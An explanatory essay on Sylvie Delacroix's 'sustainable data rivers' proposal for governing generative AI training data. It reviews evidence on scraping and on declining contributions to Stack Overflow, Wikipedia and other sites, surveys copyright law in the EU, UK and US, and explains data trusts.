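# Sylvie Delacroix's "sustainable data rivers" proposal for generative AI training data

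## What does Delacroix mean by "sustainable data rivers"?

"Sustainable data rivers" is Sylvie Delacroix's proposal for how societies should govern the data used to train generative AI. Delacroix is a legal theorist and philosopher who holds the Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law at King's College London and directs its Centre for Data Futures. According to King's College London's *Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, her research ranges from the role of habit in ethical life to how groups can act together on their data. The work on data led in 2022 to the first pilots of data trusts, in which people pool their rights over data and a trustee exercises those rights for them. In the proposal, Delacroix compares data flowing through a society to water flowing through a river basin. Anyone who draws on the flow or pollutes it affects everyone else along it, so somebody has to look after the whole river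 rather than just settle each user's claims separately.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It became familiar through ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022 and which had 100 million monthly active users within two months, according to *From co-generated data to generative AI* (2024). Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, images and code, called training data. They repeatedly make small adjustments to the model's internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to what people actually wrote or drew. A model can draft a decent condolence letter because many people have written such letters and some of them ended up online.

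Developers got much of this material by scraping, the automated copying of websites, often without asking those who made the content. Botero Arcila, in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*, lists social media, Wikipedia and the news among the sources that companies such as OpenAI and Google have used, though the companies disclose few details. Being publicly readable doesn't place these pages in the public domain, which consists of unowned works that anyone may use. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, in *(Un)stable diffusions*, write that developers could not have trained the large language models behind ChatGPT without public data and public participation. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, describes AI companies that now combine scraping with data from their own users, licensed collections and, increasingly, synthetic data, which AI models generate. Synthetic data still derives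 from human work because the models that produce it were first trained on human work.

### From the working paper to the lecture

Delacroix first made the argument in a 2023 working paper, *Data Rivers: Carving Out the Public Domain in the Age of Generative AI*, asking whether generative AI might be undermining the "data ecosystems" that made it possible. A data ecosystem here means the people, platforms, rules and habits through which a society makes, shares and uses data. Delacroix phrased the first danger as a "what if", so it is a hypothesis that has to be tested against studies of how people behave online.

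The second danger is restricted public access to generative AI tools. Delacroix considers this existential threat "arguably greater" than the one to developers, which occupied regulators and courts in 2023. In Europe and Britain, the dispute was over text and data mining exceptions, which permit copying protected works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. In the United States, it was over fair use, the doctrine under which courts excuse some unlicensed copying. Delacroix agrees that intellectual property "fences" around online material are "an existential threat" to a tool like GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. But corporations were being heard, while members of the public had no reliable way to influence how the law rebalances rights and responsibilities.

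The abstract leaves open whom "greater" applies to. A natural reading is that if prices or owners' terms shut the public out of tools built from material it supplied, then work from nearly everyone serves a few, and people lose both a reason to contribute and a way to take part in public culture. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, also from 2023, proposes a public trust to hold training data, based on a similar complaint that in AI development "the fruits of the commons are captured by the few". The digital commons is the set of online resources that many people build and anyone may use, such as Wikipedia.

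The proposal is not a plea for stronger copyright, which might even make the access problem worse. Kristelia García observes in the online magazine ProMarket that the largest AI firms can afford to license good data from publishers like the *New York Times* while smaller startups cannot, which risks concentrating the market. If that happened, the public would depend heavily on the terms set by a few very large suppliers.

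Delacroix does not want less AI. For technologies such as GPT-4 to "live up to their potential", the working paper recommends investing, alongside regulation from above, in "bottom-up empowerment infrastructure", her phrase for structures through which people act together on their data. She took a similar position before ChatGPT's release. In a 2021 statement included in the University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Law School researcher contributes to joint report on data trusts*, she rejected a "grim dilemma" between entrenching surveillance and giving up "crucial data-reliant tools".

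A journal article, *Sustainable Data Rivers?*, followed in 2024 in a special issue of *Critical AI* on large language models. Duke University Press presents *Critical AI* as an interdisciplinary journal with roots in the humanities, social sciences and arts. Delacroix's new title refers to sustainability instead of the public domain and ends with a question mark.

In May 2024 Delacroix gave a keynote lecture at the King's Festival of Artificial Intelligence on whether "we" can make the AI revolution socially sustainable. In its announcement, King's College London (2024) described data as a resource that "largely comes from us" and the ecosystem behind generative AI as fragile, facing several threats, of which only "some" are comparable in kind to those facing rivers of water. People who compare data to water or oil usually give too little attention to that qualifier.

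### How the river comparison works

Farmers, towns, factories and fish may all depend on the same river, and a withdrawal that is harmless alone may be ruinous when fifty other users make the same one. In *Editors' introduction*, Suykens, Gilissen and van Rijswick write that people around the world have already appropriated a substantial amount of the "environmental flow", the water that a river's own ecosystem needs to thrive.

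Like a river, data has many users. *From co-generated data to generative AI* uses the term "co-generated data" for data that people or organisations other than its holder helped generate. On a programming forum, for example, one person asks a question, a second answers, a third corrects the answer, and hundreds vote on it, while the company that runs the forum holds the result. Readers, search engines, researchers and AI developers all use it. The comparison could extend to environmental flow, since some of the benefit has to return to contributors, as credit, income, readers or courtesy, or they will have less reason to continue. The February 2026 policy brief *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI* (Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix, 2026) describes this as reciprocity, in which creators share their work with reasonable expectations about how others will use it, and the public,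 in return for access, owes some respect to the creators' interests.

The river comparison also covers harm that passes downstream. A tannery that fouls a river does not have to drink from it, but the village below does, even though it had no dealings with the tannery. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Data ecosystems have at least two candidates for it. If contributors resent the scraping of their site and stop posting, every later reader loses out, including those who never scraped anything. The other candidate, AI-generated content, is more like pollution. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* describes such content as contaminating the online data environment in vast quantities. According to Open Future's *We need frameworks that balance sharing and consent*, generative AI depends on the commons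 but can also discourage people from contributing and "dilute" the commons with low-quality synthetic material.

AI developers also depend on the data that their models' output pollutes. Aplin and colleagues point to research in which models got worse and less reliable when researchers trained them on AI-generated content, an effect known as model collapse when it builds up over repeated rounds. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to limit the pollution, which is unusual among polluters and politically useful. But that reason may be weak, because each developer bears only part of the damage that its own output does, and a developer that rations its output gains little if its rivals do not.

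The third step is a change in the law. Aplin and colleagues write that water law reforms worldwide have moved from "property-centred to permissions-centred systems" to deal with effects on the whole ecosystem. They mention this only briefly and name no country, but South Africa's National Water Act of 1998 fits the description well. Under the older law, owning land along a river gave the owner a right to use its water. The Act ended that right and made the national government trustee of the country's water. Before allocating any water, the authorities must set aside enough for basic human needs and for the aquatic ecosystem. Large users then generally need a licence, which runs for a limited term and carries conditions that the authorities can revise.

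Under a property system, courts decide whether one user has interfered with another's right. This copes poorly with damage that comes from hundreds of lawful withdrawals, none of them large enough to sue over. Under a permit system, an authority can determine how much the river can bear in total and then set what each user may take. Copyright works like the property system, with courts deciding whether a particular copy of a work infringed its author's right. Under a permissions-centred approach, an authority would consider how all the copying together affects a society's willingness to keep producing and sharing, and would attach conditions accordingly.

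The comparison also gives a reason against simply giving everyone ownership of their data. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* warns that new property rights would strengthen existing monopolies in the data economy and recommends rights of access that treat data as a commons.

Other metaphors draw attention to different problems. In *Public Utility for What?*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen examines the idea of treating AI systems as public utilities, like the electricity grid. She concludes that this model addresses who gets access to an infrastructure and its outputs, but does relatively little to address where the inputs come from. It would therefore cover Delacroix's second danger and largely miss the first. The river metaphor can cover both because a river has a source as well as users.

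### Where the comparison strains

The comparison with an over-used river fails for existing work, because copying data does not use it up. Water that one farmer takes from a river is no longer available to the next farm, but an encyclopedia article is still intact after developers have scraped it ten thousand times. A developer can even keep an old copy of the web, which later pollution will not affect.

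Future articles, answers and photographs are the supply that can run out, and old text is no help with a programming language released last month. Unlike taking water from a river, scraping leaves the existing work in place. It reduces the future supply only if scraping, or the tools it makes possible, lead people to produce less or restrict access to their work. Whether this happens is an empirical question about motives and money, and the "sustainability" claim depends on the answer. Anyone who doubts that link can fairly hold that open scraping does the commons no harm. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), for one, wants policy to concentrate on harmful outputs instead of restricting the collection of publicly available data for training.

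A second difference between data and water helps Delacroix's argument. Unlike rain, data comes from people who care who uses it, and they can withhold their work or make demands. That makes the supply more fragile than rainfall, but it also means that these people can negotiate. Much of the proposal's focus on collective institutions follows from this difference, which the river image alone would not suggest.

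Geography is a further problem because web pages, models and their users constantly cross borders, whereas a river authority can draw a line around a basin. Aplin and colleagues accept that transparency rules will need international coordination for this reason.

The record of water law is patchier than "reforms worldwide" implies. In *The Water Wagers*, Valquier Chavez (2026) finds that water in the American West is becoming more of a commodity and that private law offers limited remedies. In *Toward a property rights theory of legal rights for rivers*, Talbot-Jones and Bennett (2019) review systems that give control of water to individuals, communities or the state, and conclude that none has uniformly solved the problems of competing uses. England's rivers are polluted and over-abstracted despite a dense framework of environmental law, according to Montlake and Julier (2025) in *Rights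 of Rivers*. Some places have tried to go beyond permits. The Australian state of Victoria recognises the Yarra, or Birrarung, in law as a living entity, and in *Living Rivers and Recycled Water*, O'Donnell (2026) wants the river's well-being to be central to decisions about recycled water there, as data centres add to demand. The water precedent suggests that permissions let a government see and act on the whole system, though it may still do so badly.

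In the working paper, Delacroix adds the proviso that data carries traces of the past but is also "a powerful tool to envisage different futures". River management is mostly conservative work, which succeeds when it restores a healthy flow. By Delacroix's standard, a data ecosystem must also help people imagine different futures, so preserving what they have already made is not enough. The proviso matches a long-standing theme in her research, which King's College London sums up as a search for whatever compromises people's capacity to question the way things are and project themselves into the future. She has asked, for instance, whether people gain any agency when software picks their food, company and books to suit tastes inferred from their past behaviour.

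The proviso also affects who should manage the flow of data. In Delacroix's account, the public needs to help choose among possible futures. A competent regulator with good measurements might be enough if the aim were only to maintain the present flow. She wants the same bottom-up infrastructure to help reshape copyright as a "privilege", a limited grant that society can redesign, so that the law better suits the varied circumstances of the people who now make original work.

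## Does AI training weaken people's reasons to share?

People who post their work for free usually want something back. A photographer hopes for credit or clients, a blogger wants readers, and someone who answers a stranger's question may expect similar help one day. The first danger Delacroix describes depends on these returns shrinking. Developers copy the work to train a model, and people who would otherwise have visited the source get their answers from the model instead. Contributors then get less from the source, and some stop posting or close off their work. Aplin and colleagues describe this as a breakdown of reciprocity, since the copying often happens "without meaningful consent or compensation". Many creators already work in precarious, underfunded professions, so even a modest loss could push some of them out.

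AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for developers, bring site owners few visitors in return. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, a company that routes over 16% of global internet traffic. Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for every human visitor Google sent back to a site. The ratio was 1,700 pages per visitor for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Site owners put up with Google's crawler because it brought them readers, and they have much less reason to put up with the others.

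### Two ways to lose a contributor

Two different mechanisms could drive contributors away. One is extraction, where people withdraw because someone has taken their work, whether or not the resulting model competes with them. The other is substitution, where people ask a chatbot instead of visiting or posting, and may have no grievance. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the risk of undersupply, as people turn to AI for information, from the risk that the open web closes as sites restrict crawlers.

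The remedies differ too. Credit or payment might satisfy a photographer who resents the copying, but neither would bring back a programmer who can quickly get a good answer from a chatbot, because a model trained entirely on licensed text would give that answer just as fast. Substitution is an effect of using AI, and training contributes to it by making the answers good.

An invented forum can illustrate both mechanisms. Suppose that 100,000 people read it each month, that one in a thousand of them becomes a contributor each month, and that a tenth of the contributors leave each month. With 1,000 contributors, the forum gains 100 a month and loses 100, so the number holds steady. Then chatbots draw away 30% of the readers, and recruitment drops to 70 a month. Fewer contributors write fewer answers, which puts off more readers. If the forum loses another 3,500 readers (5% of the remaining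 70,000) for every 100 contributors lost, the decline levels off at about 540 contributors and 54,000 readers. The loss of readers has then grown from 30% to 46%.

Suppose instead that chatbots draw nobody away from the forum, but 14% of contributors leave each month because scraping annoys them. The same arithmetic gives about 560 contributors and 78,000 readers. The number of contributors is nearly the same in both cases, so a researcher who counts only contributors cannot tell why they left.

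### When photographers learn that their work trains AI

The best test of extraction comes from Unsplash, a stock photo site where about 360,000 contributors have shared some six million pictures that anyone may use, even commercially. In August 2020 the site released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos for uses that included training commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures were not. The site's database query didn't specify an order for choosing among eligible photos, so the selection was close to arbitrary.

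The photographers in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Professionals and successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The first reactions came two years before ChatGPT, so they are very unlikely to be a response to customers switching to AI. The effect grew once capable generative models became widely known, which suggests that fear of competition later added to the grievance.

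The size of the reaction is surprising because these photographers had already agreed to let anyone use their photos for free. The estimate may also be too low, since Unsplash had opened its whole collection to non-commercial researchers, which partly affected the comparison group. But the photographers didn't change what they posted on Instagram, so their withdrawal from a site that gave pictures away is bad for the digital commons but not much of a threat to photography. Peukert and colleagues calculate that releasing the entire catalogue for commercial AI would have halved the flow of new pictures. This figure is a rough extrapolation from one site, and stock photographers may care more about commercial use than people who answer questions for fun.

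### Closing the door to crawlers

Website owners can also withdraw material, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets in *Consent in Crisis*, using archived copies of pages from 2016 to April 2024. They measured restrictions in tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model processes. Sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archiving organisation's crawler accounted for about 1% of the tokens in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. In a year, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% among the largest and best-maintained sources, and from 3% to nearly 45% among large news sites.

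More recent figures are for websites rather than tokens, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 9.1% fully blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Only 6.5% blocked the OpenAI crawler that fetches a page when a user asks for it. Site owners seem somewhat more tolerant of a crawler that might bring them a reader, as the reciprocity argument would predict.

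This is weaker evidence of extraction than the Unsplash study, because owners block crawlers for several reasons. Some want a licensing deal, and some news sites block every popular AI crawler except that of a company they have a contract with. *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) mentions another motive, stopping bots from overwhelming a site's servers. OpenAI only announced GPTBot in summer 2023, so some owners may have objected earlier but had no named crawler to block. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, so a block since then may reflect Cloudflare's choice more than the owner's. On a forum, the company decides whether to block crawlers, whatever the contributors think.

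Human readers can also still open a page that blocks crawlers. The public loses more when owners put up paywalls or sell exclusive access, and Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) report both in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*. Blocks also keep out organisations that serve the public. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of large sources for one dataset, sites holding 13.3% of the tokens shut out Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that many researchers use. Robots.txt has no legal force of its own, and Cooper and colleagues write that bots fetching pages for AI tools in real time increasingly ignore opt-outs.

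### Stack Overflow and Reddit

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has had the most dramatic decline. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the monthly numbers of new questions from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
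| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions asked on the site had therefore fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame moderators who quickly closed questions as duplicates and regulars who were rude to beginners. But the earlier decline averaged only about 7% a year, and at that rate programmers would still have asked roughly 82,000 questions in September 2026. Rudeness may explain why so many people were ready to leave, but it can't account for a 99% fall in under four years.

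*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods* (2023) reports that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. The drop was 15.6% relative to four platforms where ChatGPT seemed a poorer replacement. Votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests that the remaining posts were of about the same quality as before.

The kinds of questions that disappeared suggest substitution, with people asking AI models instead of posting. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort a sample of Python programming questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the sample before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions declined mainly in topics that already had plenty of material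 on the site, where a model trained on that material should do best. The same analysis for 2019 to 2022 showed no similar shift in topics. Resentment over scraping would not obviously reduce basic questions more than advanced ones.

Han and colleagues measured advanced questions as a share of a shrinking total, so their conclusion that more complex knowledge "persists" is too optimistic. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

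The people who answer questions are leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Either mechanism could explain this. Experts may dislike having their answers scraped, have fewer interesting questions to answer, or be asking a chatbot themselves.

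The pattern is different on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 forums for practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby forums where a chatbot is a poorer replacement. Between December 2022 and May 2023, posts in the advice forums rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby forums, compared with the same months a year earlier, and the data ruled out any fall larger than 3.4%. AI-text detectors found too small an increase in AI-written posts to hide a fall in human posts as large as even the smallest decline that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

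Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as the published ones, because different kinds of forum had been drifting apart for years. They also object to comparing Stack Overflow with other websites, because any trouble specific to Stack Overflow then looks like an effect of AI. These are good reasons to distrust early estimates of 15% or 25%, but not to doubt that something drastic happened at Stack Overflow later. The Reddit result shows that people did not immediately stop asking each other for advice, but its main comparison ends in May 2023, when chatbots were new and much weaker, so it is little evidence about 2026.

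### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's readers and contributors can be studied separately. The most convincing evidence on readers concerns Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but not yet in Germany or France. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this difference to compare search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the German or French versions of the same articles. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French, or around 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger.

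Data on individual browsing fit this but are less conclusive. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 people in the United States in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. However, people may click less anyway on the kinds of question that trigger a summary. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan avoid this problem by comparing versions of the same article.

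In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported about 8% fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024. The foundation attributes the decline to generative AI and search summaries, according to the Pew Research Center. Pew also counts more than 88 billion page views by bots in 2025, which use the servers but don't bring in donations. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the foundation fears fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors.

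Wikipedia's volunteers plausibly start as readers. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the foundation's board, describes the usual route, in which someone reads an article, notices a mistake and clicks "edit". New registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. But much of that period came before ChatGPT, and Henner doubts that AI is the main cause. He points to younger people who scroll through short fragments and seldom read articles, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Edits meanwhile rose by 37%, so the supply of work has held up so far, though with fewer newcomers.

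Other data on editors are mixed. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025), Wikimedia's projects had 2,113 more new active editors in July 2025 than in July 2024. Nearly all of the growth was in Wikidata, a database of facts, and Commons, a library of images and other media, so it is little reassurance about Wikipedia itself. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares recently created articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that do not. Edits to the first group hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, while edits to the second group increased. This gap would be expected if ChatGPT were replacing Wikipedia, but it reflects a difference in growth rather than a fall in editing. There is therefore good evidence that AI takes readers from Wikipedia, but still only weak evidence that it takes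 editors. None of this evidence measures whether editors resent the use of their work.

An AI product can apparently send visitors back to its sources if its maker designs it that way. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews increased both the number of comments on Reddit and the number of people commenting. The Overviews cite and link to Reddit especially often, and Google and Reddit have a data-sharing agreement.

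### Do the models suffer as well?

Model collapse could make AI developers share in the damage. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand uses a certain regional idiom, and a model learns from 1,000 human sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idiom. If so, the model never produces it, and a second model trained only on the first model's output cannot recover it. Each generation may lose other rare expressions in the same way, so the text becomes steadily blander. Constantin and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024) for this effect.

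The standard reply is that developers can keep including the human text they already hold in later training sets. If every later set includes the original 1,000 sentences, any idiom they contain remains available to every later model. Constantin and colleagues cite other work in which synthetic data needs this kind of "seeding with real data". Developers can therefore largely avoid the severe form of collapse, though old text still leaves them short of material on new subjects.

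So far, AI developers have coped with this as well. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the industry had reached "peak data", but models kept improving through 2026. They improved even at programming, although few people still posted on its main public forum. Developers can draw on documentation and published code, pay experts, license private archives and generate synthetic examples. Programming is also an unusually easy case, because a developer can run generated code to see if it works. Accounts of local history or medical experience can't be tested this way, so a shortage of new human accounts might matter more in those subjects.

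The danger to the commons therefore looks greater and nearer than the danger to the models, which further weakens developers' selfish reason to look after their sources. Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replies that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". That is fair for the millions of old answers, but programmers now mostly solve new problems in private chats. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a privatisation of data flows. AI companies can learn from those chats where their terms allow, but a beginner with the same problem next year can't read them.

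## How would data trusts and collective bargaining restore the balance?

Copyright lets an author object when someone copies a particular work. It does nothing for a forum whose readers have left for a chatbot, and little for an illustrator who can't tell which companies have used her drawings. Rightsholders can opt out, which means stating that developers may not train on a work, but Aplin and colleagues point out that they must find every online copy, deal with a different opt-out system on each site and pay for enforcement. The brief concludes that copyright reform is "necessary but insufficient", and Delacroix, quoted in King's College London's *Centre for Data Futures publishes policy recommendations to protect creative sector* (2026), says that it "cannot do the heavy lifting alone".

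Reform is still necessary because creators can bargain only over what they can refuse, which varied a good deal between countries in late 2026.

### What the law allowed in late 2026

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Research organisations and cultural institutions may mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Anyone else, including a company, may mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission by the non-profit behind many free licences, says that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a common standard and an EU registry.

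Lawyers disagree about whether the commercial exception covers generative AI, because legislators wrote it before ChatGPT. The EU's Court of Justice may not settle this soon. In its first case on generative AI and copyright, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026), the court's adviser Maciej Szpunar urged it in November not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. In the headings of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he nevertheless states that training involves reproduction and suggests that the exception covers it. His opinion does not bind the judges, and two more cases are pending.

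Szpunar takes a stricter view of chatbots that fetch news articles to answer questions. He thinks they can infringe press publishers' rights if their answers systematically reproduce an article's recognisable expression and leave users with no need to open the original. This test addresses substitution, the mechanism that best explains Stack Overflow's decline, but it doesn't protect forum volunteers or the facts in an article.

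The EU is also reviewing its copyright rules. The European Parliament called for new protections in March 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The Commission then ran a consultation on AI and other copyright questions until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

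Britain's copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for commercial mining, with an opt-out, and its consultation drew 11,520 responses, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*. When the government published its conclusions in March 2026, it had "essentially binned all of its options" and would watch litigation, the economy and other countries' rules, writes Fairhurst (2026) in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*. By October the chair of the responsible parliamentary committee was asking which minister was in charge of the subject, according to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026).

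The British courts have not filled the gap. Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI but dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial (DLA Piper, 2026). It gave up its main training claim because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The case shows how easily a developer can avoid a strict national rule by training elsewhere.

American law is friendlier to developers, though courts have not agreed on why. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later another judge there, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown enough harm to their market, but he warned that such training would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected the fair use defense of ROSS Intelligence, which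 had trained a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, with final approval in July 2026. The settlement compensated copyright owners for how Anthropic had obtained the books, not for the training, so a developer that bought its copies would owe nothing under Alsup's reasoning. It covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, so people who had answered questions on forums got nothing.

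### Copyright as a privilege

Delacroix wants to develop the idea of copyright as a privilege. This contrasts with the view that authors have a natural right to their work because they made it, and that the law merely recognises that right. Britain's Statute of Anne, which took effect in 1710, fits the idea of a privilege well. It was an act "for the encouragement of learning" that gave authors fourteen years of protection for new books, renewable once if they were still alive.

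If copyright is a grant, lawmakers can ask whether the same grant suits everyone. A stock photographer may want a fee, while a musician may care more about being heard. *Dams In the Infinite River* describes how many creators now use platforms as advertising and earn their money from live shows, merchandise or branding. These creators depend on credit and visibility, and strict copyright enforcement may even send their audience to knock-offs. A Wikipedia editor has already given the work away, but might want AI products to link back to the encyclopedia and help pay for its servers.

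A redesigned copyright, which Delacroix's abstract doesn't describe, could require payment for some uses and credit for others, and leave some free. Creative Commons suggests a levy that would support open information through a common fund, without giving individuals a right to payment. That could suit Wikipedia, where thousands of people may have edited the same article and nobody could sensibly divide a fee between them.

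Creators have some reason to be wary of this view, because society can also take back what it has granted. The British opt-out proposal was a redesign of copyright that would have helped AI developers at the expense of many creators. A natural right at least gives an author grounds to refuse that don't depend on the public benefit. Delacroix's political safeguard is organisations strong enough to let creators and the public influence the redesign. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, also limits what countries can change. It prevents its members from making foreign authors register their works and generally requires protection for the author's life plus fifty years.

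### How the data trust works

In 2019, Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, had set out a design for such an organisation in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, as a way for people to control their personal data together. Lawrence had publicly suggested the idea in 2016.

The harm they had in mind builds up slowly. A stranger can learn very little from one supermarket receipt, but may learn more from years of receipts, searches and journeys than a person would tell a friend. Companies use such records to decide which adverts and news people see, or whether they can get a loan. Most of these decisions are too small to be worth challenging, but together they can leave people with less say over how others see them and who they might become, because their past keeps counting against them.

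Delacroix and Lawrence argue that giving people ownership of their data would not help much. They borrow an early form of the river comparison from the legal scholar Barbara Evans. Rights over data are more like those of a riverbank landowner, who has to consider the neighbours downstream, than like a homeowner's right to lock the door. Ownership would also leave each person to monitor and negotiate alone, which few have the time or knowledge to do, and money is poor compensation for losing control over one's identity.

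Delacroix and Lawrence consider regulation necessary because individuals can rarely bargain with a large platform, so the law has to limit what the platform may demand. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does this and gives people rights over their data, but hardly anyone uses those rights. They cite research in which some large organisations had never received an access request, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years. A general rule also sets the same balance between risk and benefit for everyone, even though people might choose differently for themselves.

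Members of a data trust would pool three of their GDPR rights. The right of access lets the trustee find out what data a company holds. The trustee can use portability to move data to organisations that respect the trust's terms, and erasure to withdraw it from those that don't, which gives companies a reason to comply. Both of these rights have limits. A company can refuse erasure on several grounds, and portability covers only data that the member provided, not what the company inferred from it.

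One objection to data trusts was that data is not property and so cannot be held in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a trustee holds rights, not things. The trustee of a bank account, for example, holds a right to be paid by the bank rather than the banknotes themselves. A separate difficulty is whether current law lets people hand their GDPR rights to a trustee.

The trustee owes the members a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally in their interest. This is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. A trustee may earn a fee but may not otherwise profit from the trust or let personal interests conflict with the members'. If a member sues, the trustee must prove they acted properly, and a court can intervene.

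Because of this duty of loyalty, Delacroix and Lawrence want trustees who are independent of the companies using the data. A platform that has to earn as much as possible from its users' data for its shareholders can't also be wholly loyal to the users. Delacroix and Lawrence compare such a platform to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. They therefore disagree with the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, who had suggested that platforms themselves could become "information fiduciaries".

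If a trust had enough members, its trustee could negotiate terms that an individual can only accept. When a social network changed its terms, the trustee would respond for all the members. Trusts could also make it easier to share data. Nutrition researchers, for instance, would like to use supermarket loyalty card data because people misreport what they eat. A trust could authorise this in advance on conditions its members had accepted.

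Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts because people disagree about what their data is for. One trust might share health records generously with researchers, another might seek the highest price and a third might keep risk to a minimum. Members could switch between trusts, and the competition would show them that they had a choice. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as an "ecology of trusts" that lets people make collective choices and resolve conflicts, which they cannot do through a private agreement between one user and one platform.

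Regulation would set limits on all the trusts and might, for example, require them to share certain health data. Since many people would never join a trust on their own initiative, Delacroix and Lawrence also consider publicly funded default trusts, similar to automatic enrolment in a pension. They warn that this is paternalistic and would need regular review and an easy way to leave.

### From personal data to creative work

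A trust for creative work is easier in some respects, because authors can already assign or license their copyright, and musicians have pooled theirs in collecting societies since the nineteenth century. In the EU, a trustee could opt out for thousands of members at once and then offer developers a licence.

Withdrawing a photograph from a finished model is harder than deleting a customer's address from a database, because the developer has no simple way to remove the photograph's influence. The trustee's leverage therefore comes from threatening to withhold work from future models, which matters most for new subjects and styles.

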